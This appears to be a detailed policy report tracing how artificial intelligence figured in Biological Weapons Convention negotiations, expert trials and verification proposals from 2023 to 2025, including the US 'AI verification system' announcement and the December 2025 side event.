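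The Trieste experts noticed that their discussions tended to drift towards the dangers, although they saw many beneficial uses. One reason, a speaker in the online meeting had suggested, is that people lack good tools for assessing benefits and so leave them out of the calculation.

The technical report makes no formal recommendations. The InterAcademy Partnership had said the trial's main goal was to simulate the advisory process, using AI as the topic. States parties had not given the experts a mandate to advise them on AI, and the schedule left little time to negotiate advice. Forman drafted the report overnight and the experts revised it during the meeting, whereas an established board would probably need about a month. The experts accepted the report as an accurate record of their discussion, which is easier than agreeing on what governments should do.

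Even so, several ideas in it come close to recommendations. The experts generally agreed that a temporary working group might usefully examine selected benefits and risks of AI. They said that to examine protein design and altered pathogens, the group would need expertise in fields including virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI modelling. They stressed the importance of continuously reviewing trends in AI, which could become a standing agenda item for the science advisory mechanism. They also suggested a primer for states parties that would define AI tools, give examples of their use in biology and explain what it takes to turn a digital design into something physical.

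### What the trial showed about an advisory body

The organisers concluded that the hybrid was feasible and beneficial, and that it was more than a political compromise. In their account, the open body identifies and refines a topic, and the smaller one then examines it in depth. Their own documents only partly support this. The November agenda covered the benefits and risks of AI, and the four questions in Trieste covered them again, divided into two fields. The InterAcademy Partnership also acknowledges that the Trieste groups raised many of the same issues as the online meeting. The larger group had not narrowed the subject much, but the smaller one did single out protein design for closer study.

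The trial was more informative about practical matters. AI required expertise from well outside the traditional life sciences. The organisers found much of it through the academies' networks, and states parties suggested some names. They concluded that a real body would also need social scientists. They chose experts for their scientific credentials while balancing region, gender and career stage. They defined regions by the UN's regional groups instead of the BWC's traditional groupings. Name tags in Trieste identified people as individuals, not as representatives of countries. The partnership also helped participants get visas, which someone would have to do for every in-person meeting of a permanent body.

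Two problems raised in November would be harder for a real advisory body to solve. First, if experts proposed a temporary working group in January and needed approval from the annual Meeting of States Parties, they might wait until December to start, and AI tools can change considerably in that time. Second, some advisory bodies use a scoping paper to define the question before experts begin, and whoever drafts it has a great deal of influence over the answer. The trial's organisers could settle such matters themselves, but in the BWC governments would probably contest them.

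The trial left out much of the politics. The organisers chose the subject, invited the experts and evaluated the trial themselves. No government had to accept an unwelcome finding or agree to pay for the next meeting. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Convening Global Biosecurity Experts in Trieste* noted that no state party had openly opposed a science advisory body and that the open questions were about its structure. The trial showed that scientists from many countries could discuss AI within such a structure and accept a common record, but it could not show whether their governments would allow them to do so.

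### How the results reached delegates

Diplomats observed the exercise, and the partnership later published both reports. One of the vice-chairs in Trieste was Peter Ahabwe of Uganda's emergency health operations centre. CBW Events' *Discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2024) lists a Peter Babigumira Ahabwe of Uganda, apparently the same man, among the Friends of the Chair on science by August 2024. If so, he helped to lead the experts' discussion of AI and then helped to draft the real mechanism, though this does not show that he brought the experts' ideas on AI into the draft.

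The fourth session was an obvious occasion to present the trial's results, but none of the events that UNODA (2024) lists as held alongside it by governments and organisations was announced as being about AI or the trial. Three of the people who had run the Trieste meeting spoke at these events, so delegates could meet them there. Forman took part in an American event on engaging scientists, women and young people. Kayhan Azadmanesh of the Pasteur Institute of Iran spoke at an Iranian and Cuban event on the benefits of scientific cooperation and the obstacles to it. Maria Espona of Argentina presented a study of voluntary transparency measures.

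### The third session, December 2023

The Working Group held its third session between the two meetings of the trial. It discussed confidence-building on the first day, 4 December 2023, and compliance and verification over the next three. The online meeting had connected AI with both topics less than three weeks earlier, but governments were dealing with more basic problems. They had not formally discussed verification together for over two decades. The Friends of the Chair proposed that any new arrangement be politically palatable, technologically feasible and financially viable. An AI system for analysing trade or laboratory data would have to meet the same three criteria. Political acceptance would probably be the hardest to achieve, since governments would have to agree on whose data the system examined.

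The CBW Events catalogue lists a three-page paper from the United Kingdom, WP.6, titled "Building global biosecurity via confidence in compliance with the BWC". At the Meeting of States Parties the following week, the UK listed the causes of changing biological risks as the pandemic, globalisation, climate change and "advancing technologies", a point its *United Kingdom National Statement* (2023) attributes to many delegations in the Working Group. The phrase "advancing technologies" could include AI but does not name it. The accounts of confidence-building and verification that CBW Events published a year later refer back to the 2023 debates but describe no proposal on AI from them.

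### One British paper in August 2024

When the Working Group returned to science in August 2024, the United Kingdom was the only state to submit a paper on scientific advances. The paper, another numbered WP.6, gave examples of advances described in its title as "relevant to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and worthy of review". Like the British survey of August 2023, it offered examples for a future scientific review, and the two papers were similar in length, at seven and eight pages.

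Neither title mentions AI, so the titles don't show whether Britain had given the subject more or less weight. The clearest difference is that the 2023 survey came with a second British paper on how to organise a review, whereas by August 2024 the Friends of the Chair had circulated their own draft elements for the mechanism. The United Kingdom could therefore leave the design to them and concentrate on what the mechanism should examine.

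AI was still prominent in the commentary on the session. In CBW Events' *A return to scientific and technological developments* (2024), Guthrie used AI, as in the 2023 briefing, to illustrate the need to work out the implications of new technologies. Guthrie, rather than a delegation, chose this example.

The debate on 21 and 22 August 2024 centred on designing the mechanism that would review the science, rather than on the science itself. Delegations spoke about how such a review could benefit areas from verification to cooperation. A year earlier, AI had been the most frequently cited example of an advance from outside biology, but the CBW Events account of the 2024 debate mentions no particular technology. About a quarter of the discussion also took place in private, so the absence of AI from the account does not show that governments had lost interest in it.

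Several of the delegates' concerns matched experiences in the trial. They put much more emphasis than before on recording minority opinions in the mechanism's reports. This could matter a good deal for reports on AI, because a summary that blended the alarmed and sceptical positions would conceal the main disagreement. Delegates also worried that the cost of taking part would favour experts from wealthier countries. The mechanism might be approved for a trial period and then need renewal, which would force states parties to check how well it was working. Some delegates feared that a government would then be able to block renewal to win concessions, and a panel could lose its mandate halfway through a study of AI.

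### The fifth session and the Meeting of States Parties

The fifth session opened on 2 December 2024 with a dispute over who could submit papers. Russia would not agree to let the European Union, an observer, submit its views as official documents. It said the last such papers, at the third session, had criticised Russia. The CBW Events review of the Working Group's science papers nevertheless lists the European Union's WP.17 as the session's one relevant paper. Each of the two sessions in 2024 had only one such paper, compared with eight in August 2023.

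The second day covered confidence-building. The Friends of the Chair suggested that experts regularly review the reporting forms, since scientific developments could change which information was relevant. Such a review could consider whether states should report on AI-assisted biological research. The Chair announced that 105 states parties had submitted their reports for the year, and Cameroon's report brought the total to 106 that day, equalling the record set in 2023. AI summaries of the reports, an idea the experts had raised, would therefore have covered little more than half of the states parties.

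The Friends also listed ways to make better use of the reports. The treaty's support unit might produce a quantitative assessment, or states might review one another's submissions or set up a procedure for clarifying doubtful entries. Software could help with the assessment in particular. The daily reports collected with CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024) describe these options without mentioning AI, and note that all would take resources.

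The verification debate on 4 and 5 December was similar, and its summary mentions neither AI nor the academies' trial. The Friends of the Chair asked what process could identify suitable measures, taking account of history and "technological advancements". Delegates stressed the need to understand how threats would evolve and the difficulty of distinguishing natural from deliberate disease. Participants in the trial had discussed AI in relation to both problems. Government experts had last studied verification techniques jointly in 1993, when they identified 21 possible measures, so the delegations had no common technical assessment of the AI tools of 2024 to start from.

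CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reports that consultations on the Chair's proposal to adopt the science advisory and cooperation mechanisms stopped abruptly on 12 December. The Working Group agreed on neither mechanism. On the morning of 13 December, Meyer gave a speech that Guthrie, in CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), called the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy.

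States parties met again on 16 to 18 December for their annual meeting. UNODA's document list includes a national statement from Thailand (WP.24) and a joint paper from the members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (WP.25). Indonesia and Algeria also submitted general statements, and Australia wrote about the value of inclusive participation. AI does not appear in any of these titles, and the Thai and ASEAN titles are too generic to show whether the papers discussed it. The dispute over access is clearer in two other papers. Cuba submitted one that called the American blockade a violation of Article X, while the United States submitted a report on how it was implementing the same article.

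## August 2025: AI in statements on science, cooperation and verification

When the Working Group met again on 11 August 2025, delegations had a nine-page working draft, which the Chair called the rolling text. They spent much of the two-week session commenting on it, one topic at a time. The session therefore dealt less with new science than the one in August 2023, and accounts of it rarely mention AI.

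Guthrie's daily reports, collected in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), cover all five topics on the agenda. They mention AI only in Guthrie's own background briefing, as an example, much as the 2023 and 2024 briefings did. The reports name few speakers, so a delegation could have talked about AI without the reports recording it.

Governments also submitted far fewer working papers. The CBW Events catalogue lists six for the session, compared with 27 in August 2023. Three are from Russia, two from Chile and one from Australia. None of the titles mentions AI. The United Kingdom, which had submitted a survey of relevant science in both 2023 and 2024, has no paper on the list.

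### Cooperation

Delegations discussed cooperation on 11 and 12 August. South Africa spoke for the African Group, Cabo Verde for the Portuguese-speaking states and Uganda for the non-aligned states. According to CBW Events, delegations broadly agreed that the BWC needs better cooperation but repeated their old positions on sanctions and export controls. Iran had applied the access argument to AI at the chemical weapons conference in 2024, but the CBW Events account doesn't record any delegation doing so in this debate.

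Uganda's four-page statement for the non-aligned states and Mozambique's three-page statement each covered all the topics, which left little room for any one technology. The Netherlands had more room, with six pages on cooperation alone. The titles of these statements, and of two-page statements from Laos and Palestine, are too general to show whether the speakers named AI.

The rolling text included proposals that did not mention AI but could spread AI skills: an International Biosecurity Education Network, a laboratory network for partnerships and training, and a fellowship programme. A fellowship could, for example, teach a biologist to use a protein design model and test its results. Delegates responded positively to the proposals, although some worried about duplicating existing networks.

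Delegations disagreed most strongly about whether recipient countries should pay part of a project's cost. Many said that even a small contribution would deter some countries from applying, while others thought it would give recipients a reason to keep the project going. Pakistan again raised a 2023 idea, "voluntary but assessed contributions", which would make the fund's income more predictable. Since the experts in Trieste had considered the cost of adopting AI an obstacle in itself, the rule on cost-sharing could easily matter more to a poorer institute than whether the fund's terms mention AI.

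### Science and "technology-agnostic" text

The science debate began on Wednesday 13 August and was over by Thursday lunchtime, when nobody else wanted to speak. Delegations most concerned with security emphasised the need to understand new threats, while those most concerned with development emphasised cooperation. Neither group criticised the other. Many speakers were frustrated that the science advisory mechanism was taking so long.

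The most important exchange for AI was about whether the rolling text should refer to particular technologies. Some paragraphs did, and several delegates warned against this because science would move on and new concerns would emerge. They wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic". Guthrie added that many analysts think the BWC has lasted so long because its definitions do not list technologies.

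The argument for general wording is a good one, because states would use the text for years if the Review Conference adopts it in 2027, and a paragraph written around the AI tools of 2025 could soon look dated. But general wording does not direct anyone to study AI. It leaves that choice to a later body, where states would have to agree on the topic again. A delegation could be very worried about AI and still prefer general wording, so the absence of AI from a draft is poor evidence of what governments think about it.

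Several delegations put their views on science in writing. South Africa posted a five-page statement, apparently the one it delivered for the African Group. UNODA (2025) lists two statements from the Netherlands, one on the science section of the rolling text and one on the mechanism, and a statement from Qatar in Arabic. China, Brazil and Pakistan made a joint statement on the Tianjin guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct. The titles of these statements refer to science, the mechanism or codes of conduct, and do not show whether any of them discussed AI.

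Russia's three-page WP.2 set out "fundamental principles" for the future science mechanism. Chile's WP.5 proposed a plan for measures on science with a focus on biosafety, biosecurity and "bio custody", apparently the safekeeping of biological material. The catalogue dates WP.5 to 18 August, after the plenary had finished discussing science.

Russia's WP.2, Chile's WP.5, or both may have named AI. *Youth BWC Reflections* reports that states parties identified synthetic biology and AI as "key challenges" and suggested a "Mechanism for the Review of Scientific and Technological Achievements Relevant to the BWC", which is almost exactly the name in the title of WP.2. It also describes a proposed national network for "active disease surveillance, biosecurity, and biocustody", which resembles the title of WP.5. If it is summarising these two papers, at least one government presented AI as a risk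 at the session. However, it attributes the point to states parties in general, and the match with Russia and Chile rests only on similar phrases. Russia is a slightly more likely source for the pairing of synthetic biology with AI, because a Russian paper in 2023 was about synthetic biology.

### Advice on who should study AI

Outside experts were more explicit. In May 2024 the International Science Council (ISC), a non-governmental organisation of 250 scientific unions, academies, research councils and similar bodies, won a grant to give the Working Group scientific advice. It formed an expert group that held online discussions with the Friends of the Chair, the diplomats who were drafting text on science advice and verification, and then wrote papers on both topics.

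*Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) mentions AI only briefly. Forman is the scientist who played the science advisor in Trieste. The paper lists AI and quantum computing among the advances that make new science harder to assess, and recommends that the advisory body include experts in emerging technologies, "especially artificial intelligence and robotics". It also points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the CWC and launched an open challenge inviting people from outside the field to propose ways AI could help it implement that treaty. The BWC could copy such a challenge fairly cheaply, though it has no comparable organisation to run one.

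The paper's most useful idea for AI is a way of choosing topics. The hybrid design then under discussion paired an open review group with a reporting committee of up to 25 members. Forman and colleagues suggest that the review group score each possible topic from 1 to 5 on criteria including relevance to the treaty, maturity, urgency, potential for weaponisation, potential benefit and feasibility of regulation. The committee would then concentrate on the highest-scoring topics.

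AI would probably score well on most of these criteria, but novelty is harder to judge. The paper's test is whether a technology is truly new or only another way of doing what people can already do, and experts disagree about this for AI. Language models and biological design tools might also deserve quite different scores, so the result could depend on whether the group treated AI as one topic or several.

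Forman and colleagues share the concern, raised in the academies' trial, that the body might have to wait too long for states parties to set its topics. They also caution against focusing too readily on the latest breakthroughs. A body that could choose some of its own topics would be better placed to avoid both problems.

Delegations discussed other parts of the design, such as how to select the committee, what consensus should mean in a scientific report, and whether the mechanism should deal with verification. On 21 August the Chair proposed that the President of the Review Conference choose the committee's members from states' nominations, after consultations. The proposal was well received, but CBW Events reports no discussion of how many members should understand AI. The President might have no AI experts to choose from unless some states deliberately nominated them.

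### The side event on AI and the life sciences

On the first day of the science debate, delegates could also attend an event specifically about AI, "Reducing Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences" (NTI, 2025). The event promoted a high-level statement on biosecurity risks at this convergence by the AIxBio Global Forum, an NTI-led initiative. NTI described the statement as a call to action and said the event would focus on steps for states parties and private industry, among others.

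The event's title frames AI as a risk. The event was intended for a wider audience than the negotiations, which address states. Companies and universities build many of the relevant models but have no seat in the Working Group. A statement aimed at them as well as at governments could in principle have some effect without consensus in Geneva.

A side event can influence the negotiation only if a delegation takes up its ideas there. CBW Events does not report any delegation citing the statement in the science debate or proposing text based on it. The debate ended the next day, which left delegations little time to get instructions from their capitals on a new proposal.

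### Confidence-building

The plenary turned to the annual confidence-building reports on 14 August, a day early. Daniel Feakes, head of the Implementation Support Unit, opened with a briefing. The figures in the United Nations transcript, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), help to assess the suggestion made in Trieste that AI could review and summarise these reports.

A record 113 states parties submitted reports in 2024, and 102 had already done so in 2025. But few officials seem to read them. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit surveyed about 60 officials who act as national contact points for the BWC. Only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never did. The unit cautioned that the group might not be representative. Still, 77 per cent of respondents saw value in discussing the reports together, and good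 summaries would make such a discussion easier to prepare.

Restrictions on access would limit who could produce the summaries. States had made about 65 per cent of the 2025 reports available only to other states parties, so an outside researcher using AI would have had about 36 public reports, from a treaty with 189 states parties. The support unit or a government could use all the reports, though states might object to feeding restricted documents into a commercial AI system.

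The reporting forms also predate modern AI. States parties last revised them substantially in 1991 and made only minor changes in 2011. The rolling text suggested a review process for the system, but delegations were wary of adding questions because longer forms could mean fewer reports. Bhutan said that smaller states lack resources more than political will. CBW Events describes this debate in some detail and mentions no proposal involving AI, either as a subject for the forms or as a tool for reading them. South Africa posted a separate four-page statement on the topic, whose title mentions only confidence-building and transparency.

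### AI as an inspector's tool

The ISC's other paper, *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), contains the most specific proposals on AI. It treats AI as both a source of danger and a means of finding violations. Sana Zakaria works at RAND Europe, a research institute, and Shambhavi Naik at the Takshashila Institution in India.

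Zakaria and Naik write that a weapon could come from a network of small laboratories equipped with AI design tools and benchtop machines for making DNA. Inspectors who visited only the highest-security laboratories would miss it. A watchlist of known pathogens would not be enough either, because someone might turn a seemingly harmless organism into a deadly one. They therefore want states parties to agree on a set of plausible scenarios, such as the use of AI to make a virus more harmful, and on warning signs. The signs include unusual outbreaks, odd purchases by laboratories and the hacking of biological data.

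They then list ways to update the 21 verification measures that government experts had identified in 1993. Many of their suggestions use AI.

| Proposed use of AI | What the software would examine | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite monitoring | Changes to buildings and unusual activity | A vaccine plant and a weapons plant may look alike from above |
| Drones | Facilities, in real time | The host state would have to permit the flights |
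| Scans of open sources | Social media, scientific papers, patents, and health, police and confidence-building reports | Some countries publish far more than others |
| Predictive analytics | Trade data, financial flows and research trends | Most unusual purchases have innocent explanations |
| Digital audits | Research collaborations and financial transactions | Privacy and commercial secrecy |
| Disease analysis during visits | Local patterns of illness | Deliberate outbreaks are rare, so there are few to learn from |

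They also suggest that AI could help investigators of a specific incident to model how a disease spread and judge whether the agent had evolved naturally or been engineered.

The paper presents its proposals as options and gives no error rates for any of them. Errors would matter a great deal because violations are presumably rare. If software examined 10,000 laboratories, one of which was making weapons, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones, it would produce about 100 false alarms and at most one real discovery. That might still be useful if someone could check each alarm cheaply and discreetly, but the BWC has no inspectors, so an alarm could easily become a public accusation.

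Zakaria and Naik guard against this to some extent. They say that only an investigation can establish non-compliance, and that states should be able to contest an assessment. They also propose a graded scale, so that a country with weak laboratory oversight would get help instead of a verdict of failure. They expect their proposals together to reduce the need for intrusive checks. This is plausible for satellite images but less so for software that tracks payments and research partnerships, which many governments would consider very intrusive.

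### The verification debate

Delegations discussed verification on 18 and 19 August. CBW Events reports no mention of AI, and it does not report that any delegation adopted the ISC's suggestions. Parts of the debate nevertheless show how delegations might respond to those suggestions.

Delegations broadly agreed that verification should begin with declarations, in which each state reports its own relevant activities to an international body for evaluation. AI could help that body compare declarations and look for inconsistencies. But delegations disagreed about which other measures the body should then use, and gave little detail. Some also had concerns about any use of open sources. They did not distinguish between scientific papers and social media posts, so their concerns would apply to most of what Zakaria and Naik want AI to scan.

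The ISC paper also relies on confidence-building reports, submitted on revised forms, as evidence of compliance. Many delegations regard confidence-building and compliance as separate. Feakes had told the plenary that the reports are not declarations and were not designed to assess compliance. In its statement on verification on 19 August, India (2025) said that the reports have "a separate mandate" and cannot substitute for declarations.

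India's statement identified several of the same problems as the ISC paper. India said that biosciences and technology were reshaping the threat and "creating new pathways for activities inconsistent with the BWC". It questioned whether verification could rely on lists and thresholds, wanted a way to tell natural outbreaks from deliberate ones, and was particularly interested in threats from terrorists. AI is relevant to all of these issues, but India did not mention it. The statement presented science and technology in general as a source of both opportunities and challenges.

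Most of the debate concerned a proposed open-ended working group, open to all states parties, that would meet for 20 days a year to work out verification measures. India welcomed the group but wanted the rolling text to specify its work in less detail. The group could examine AI tools if its members chose to. The support unit estimated that the meetings would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the BWC's annual budget, excluding the cost of verification itself. With a budget that size, a BWC with its own AI-assisted satellite monitoring looks a long way off, and using data that governments or other organisations already collect would be more realistic.

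Iran wanted the Working Group to treat all parts of its mandate equally, which could delay a decision on the new body. Chile submitted WP.6, a five-page plan for measures on verification and compliance, but the catalogue dates it 20 August, the day after the plenary finished discussing that topic. The paper's title does not show whether the plan covers AI.

### National implementation

National implementation was perhaps the most practical agenda heading for discussing AI, because countries can regulate AI developers at home without an international inspectorate. The plenary discussed national implementation on 19 and 20 August.

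India introduced a paper it wrote with the United States, apparently WP.3 of the previous session. According to India's *Statement* (2025), advances in science and technology bring great benefits but "also lower the barriers for misuse", and terrorists may now have more access to biological knowledge and tools than ever. People often make this argument about AI, but the two governments made it about technology as a whole. It is the clearest statement of the risk framing in the debate on national measures.

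India listed measures that governments could choose to adopt, including secure laboratory management, monitoring of high-risk agents, oversight of research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and incident reporting systems. None specifically covers AI developers, though a government could extend its research oversight to include them. Monitoring listed agents would also do little to detect newly designed ones, which is consistent with India's own doubts about lists.

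The ISC paper went further, giving risk assessments of new biological design tools as an example of what states might have to do to comply. This is a modest request, since a government could assess a tool without restricting it. But many countries lack the expertise for such assessments and would need help through international cooperation.

In the plenary, delegations argued about whether to mention codes of conduct and whether export controls were too restrictive. CBW Events doesn't record anyone applying these arguments to AI models. India offered to draft recommendations from the joint paper for the rolling text if other delegations were interested.

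### A comparison with August 2023

There is no good evidence that more states named AI in August 2025 than two years earlier, or that they did so under more agenda items. In 2023, BWPP reported that AI was delegates' most common example of an advance outside biology. Its reports for 2025 contain nothing similar. *Youth BWC Reflections* suggests that some governments called AI a challenge, but under the science heading, where delegates had already discussed it in 2023.

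In 2023 the Working Group was asking which scientific developments mattered, and speakers could hardly answer without giving examples. In 2025 it was asking whether delegations could accept particular paragraphs. Several delegations were trying to keep the names of technologies out of the text, and speakers who wanted a science advisory mechanism no longer had to explain why science was moving quickly. Fewer mentions of AI therefore do not show that governments had lost interest in it.

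By August 2025, the range of ideas about AI had grown, mostly outside the plenary. The examples from 2023 concerned medicines, more dangerous pathogens and the early detection of disease. Experts had since described how AI might help to check whether states were complying with the Convention, and had discussed a draft of their verification paper with the Friends of the Chair.

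## September to December 2025: the United States proposes AI for verification

On 23 September 2025, about a month after the August session closed, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Zakaria and Naik had suggested specific uses of AI in verification that summer, but the accounts of the August debate do not record any government proposing such a use.

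### The announcement

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", said that many countries were continuing dangerous research on man-made pathogens, and presented the verification system as a way to prevent further disasters. He hoped the UN would play a constructive role. He did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen if it found something suspicious.

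The White House and the State Department published no plan, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary on The Trench by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. From a broadcaster's recording, Zanders judged that Trump read the sentences on the BWC from a prepared text, because they were faster and more complex than his asides. If so, they were probably agreed policy. Zanders also repeated an unconfirmed rumour in Geneva that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had asked for the passage late in the drafting. That would help explain the emphasis on the pandemic and the lack of background papers.

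The announcement was surprising because the United States had rejected a draft protocol in 2001 that would have given the BWC a verification system. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the negotiators needed consensus, so their work stopped once the United States said it could not agree to any result. Some delegates had wanted to continue without the United States. Lucas Fluegel is a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute. His *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) says that in the decades after the rejection, US officials answered calls for legally binding verification with "tepid and ambiguous statements".

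Trump did not say that the United States would now accept a binding protocol or foreign inspectors in its own laboratories. A government could favour software that examines other countries' activities and still object to the inspections that the protocol would have brought.

### Responses from other governments

The United States repeated the offer a month later in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. On 22 October, it promised to strengthen the BWC with "modern tools—especially AI" and urged all countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation (United States, 2025). Zanders writes that the public heard nothing more about the project for over two months after Trump's speech, but the October statement is an exception. It added no technical detail and changed the offer somewhat, from one AI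 system for verification to a set of tools with several purposes.

Russia is the only government whose reaction the commentaries mention. Fluegel reports that it quickly called the proposal "brilliant", despite its long dispute with the United States over biological laboratories in Ukraine. But this praise doesn't seem to have led to any joint work in Geneva.

China published a policy paper on arms control on 27 November. The passage that Guthrie quotes in CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) calls for a "legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". It does not mention AI or the American proposal, so it may not have been a response to either. China wanted states to negotiate obligations, while the United States was offering technology but had not said what obligations would come with it.

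Guthrie also notes that many governments spoke about the BWC in the First Committee that autumn, but does not report what they thought of the AI system. Zanders writes that, apart from a few commentaries, "the world remained silent". Governments had little to respond to, since they could not tell whether the United States was proposing a treaty body, a shared database or a piece of software.

### The seventh session

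The Working Group's session of 8–12 December was the first since the speech. The United States did not submit a working paper on the proposal, but its mission in Geneva briefed several states parties a few days beforehand, according to Zanders. One person who attended said the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked substance or a concrete vision.

The session's format also left little time to discuss the American proposal. The Chair stopped general statements so that delegations would concentrate on the draft report, which they read paragraph by paragraph. By Friday evening they had reached page 21 of 29. Guthrie's daily reports (2025), which cover the whole week, do not record any delegation raising the proposal in the plenary. The most obvious opportunity to raise it was on 9 December, when delegates discussed a proposed open-ended group on verification.

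Two senior figures made remarks that could apply to AI, but Guthrie's reports do not quote either mentioning it. Meyer said on the first day that disease-based weapons must never appear, "whether conceived with old tools or with new ones". On 11 December Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, called for a "credible verification mechanism" that could deal with current threats and adapt to future ones (CBW Events, *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace*, 2025).

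Iran made an argument that could matter more for AI-enabled biological design. During the reading of the science section, it said that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect should fall outside the BWC, because the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover them. Guthrie objected that if members of the chemical treaty reasoned the same way about biology, some developments would escape both treaties. Toxins designed with AI are an obvious example of what could escape, since toxins are poisonous chemicals that living things produce. Both treaties currently cover them.

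The United States was also becoming more cautious about other text on science. In 2022 it had supported endorsing the Tianjin guidelines on codes of conduct, but Guthrie reports that it would no longer accept a paragraph endorsing them unless it also mentioned others. Its new interest in using AI to strengthen the BWC thus did not make it more willing to accept the Working Group's existing proposals.

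Delegates could discuss AI outside the plenary. The timetable for the United Nations' *AI and the BWC* (2025) lists a 45-minute side event on the morning of 11 December. Another event, the United Nations' *Technological Opportunities for the Biological Weapons Prohibitions Regime* (2025), followed at lunchtime. State representatives had attended a SIPRI workshop with an almost identical title in Stockholm three weeks earlier.

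### The side event of 15 December

The United States gave its fullest explanation the following Monday, at the annual Meeting of States Parties. The meeting was scheduled for three days but ended on the first because of procedural objections from Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Delegations submitted their statements in writing instead of reading them out. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 44 working papers, including WP.14 from the United States and others from Russia, China, Iran, the EU's member states and the non-aligned group. The list names only the submitters, so it does not show whether any of the papers discussed AI. WP.14 may have been the American statement for the cancelled debate.

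The side event took place over lunch. Its flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions for discussion: what AI is, how it can help combat biological weapons, and what this means for strengthening the treaty. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security. Officials from the Departments of War, Energy, and Health and Human Services spoke after him.

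American officials as senior as DiNanno rarely attend BWC meetings. In 29 years of attending them, Zanders could recall only three others: John Bolton in 2001, Ellen Tauscher in 2009 and Hillary Clinton in 2011. All three addressed the official meeting, whereas DiNanno spoke at a side event. CBW Events saw his presence as a sign of political attention but noted that many aspects of the proposal remained unresolved.

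DiNanno said that AI could strengthen implementation, improve compliance and "possibly support eventual verification measures". Verification here means independently checking whether a state is keeping its promises under the treaty. The table below lists the uses he named, as Zanders reports them.

| Use named by DiNanno | What AI would do | Would this verify compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building reports | Improve the reports and help officials to collect information and fill in the forms | No. The state would still be describing itself, though a fuller report is easier to check |
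| Flagging research | Pick out potentially problematic projects | Only in part. It could provide leads if an outside body did the flagging and could follow them up |
| National implementation | Support each government's own capabilities | No. A government would be policing people on its territory, not itself |
| Supply chains | Monitor trade relevant to the BWC | Not as a national tool. Shared data might reveal unusual purchases by a state |
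| Early detection | Notice a biological incident sooner | No. It would help the response after an attack or accident |
| Investigation and attribution | Help to establish what happened and who was responsible | Possibly, but only after an incident |
| DNA synthesis screening | Improve checks on orders for genetic material | No. It would hinder criminals and terrorists, but a state could make its own DNA |

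None of these uses would verify compliance by itself. Three of them (flagging research, monitoring supply chains and investigating incidents) could provide evidence for verification, but only if governments shared the data they collected. DiNanno presented supply-chain monitoring and investigation as national capabilities. Most of the uses would therefore help governments that want to obey the treaty, although verification is needed mainly for governments that might violate it.

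Some of the uses would still be valuable. SIPRI notes that states fail to submit reports mostly because they lack staff and time, so software that drafted the forms could increase the number submitted. SIPRI also warns that more automation might distance officials from the data they report, a concern similar to one raised at the InterAcademy Partnership's online meeting in 2023.

The supply-chain idea looks harder to carry out with general-purpose chatbots. SIPRI reports that publicly available AI assistants frequently misclassify goods when given export control lists, because the lists contain layers of conditions and exceptions. A South Korean institute has used a specialised system to make initial classifications of nuclear items, which suggests that narrower tools can help. SIPRI stresses that even with such tools, a human official should make the final decision.

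DiNanno returned to verification in the last paragraph of the speech and called for "new thinking" about it, without mentioning AI. The other officials spoke mainly about AI applications such as threat modelling, drug and vaccine development, and real-time pandemic monitoring. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how to prepare AI for verification, ensure that it worked, and stop confidence in it from eroding. According to Zanders, the panel sidestepped the questions.

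### How AI-assisted verification might work

The United States did not explain the practical steps, but other proposals give a reasonable idea of them. A government would first declare its relevant laboratories, production plants and activities. Investigators would then gather other information about the same sites. Software would convert everything into a comparable form and look for mismatches. Human analysts would review the mismatches, ask the government about any they could not explain and, if necessary, request a visit.

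The BWC does not yet have the first step, declarations, and its confidence-building reports are a poor substitute, partly because many states do not submit them regularly. SIPRI counts 136 states parties that submitted at least one report between 2020 and 2025, but only 60 of them did so every year. Another 35 had submitted none since the system began in 1987. For those countries, software could examine outside information but would have no reports to compare it with.

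The outside information might include databases of genetic sequences, as well as the satellite images, scientific papers and trade records that Zakaria and Naik had suggested. Laboratory records would be more revealing. SIPRI describes electronic systems that record what biological material a laboratory holds, which chemicals it uses, who enters and when its equipment runs. Software trained on a laboratory's normal activity can detect, for example, that staff are withdrawing samples unusually often. However, these records may contain commercial secrets or sensitive details about pathogens, so governments would probably be reluctant to give them to an international body.

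Language models seem best suited to converting the material into a comparable form. Confidence-building reports arrive as scanned documents, electronic forms and free text. A model could extract the name, type and activities of each facility and put them in a single table. SIPRI found that customs and financial authorities use similar software, but it found no use of it so far for BWC reports.

The software could then compare a country's latest declaration with its earlier ones, the declaration with outside evidence, and a site's activity with its usual pattern. For example, a government might declare one small vaccine plant while trade records show that the plant's owner has bought enough fermenters for three. The software can flag the difference, but it cannot tell whether the owner is hiding production, planning to expand or buying equipment for a brewery it also owns.

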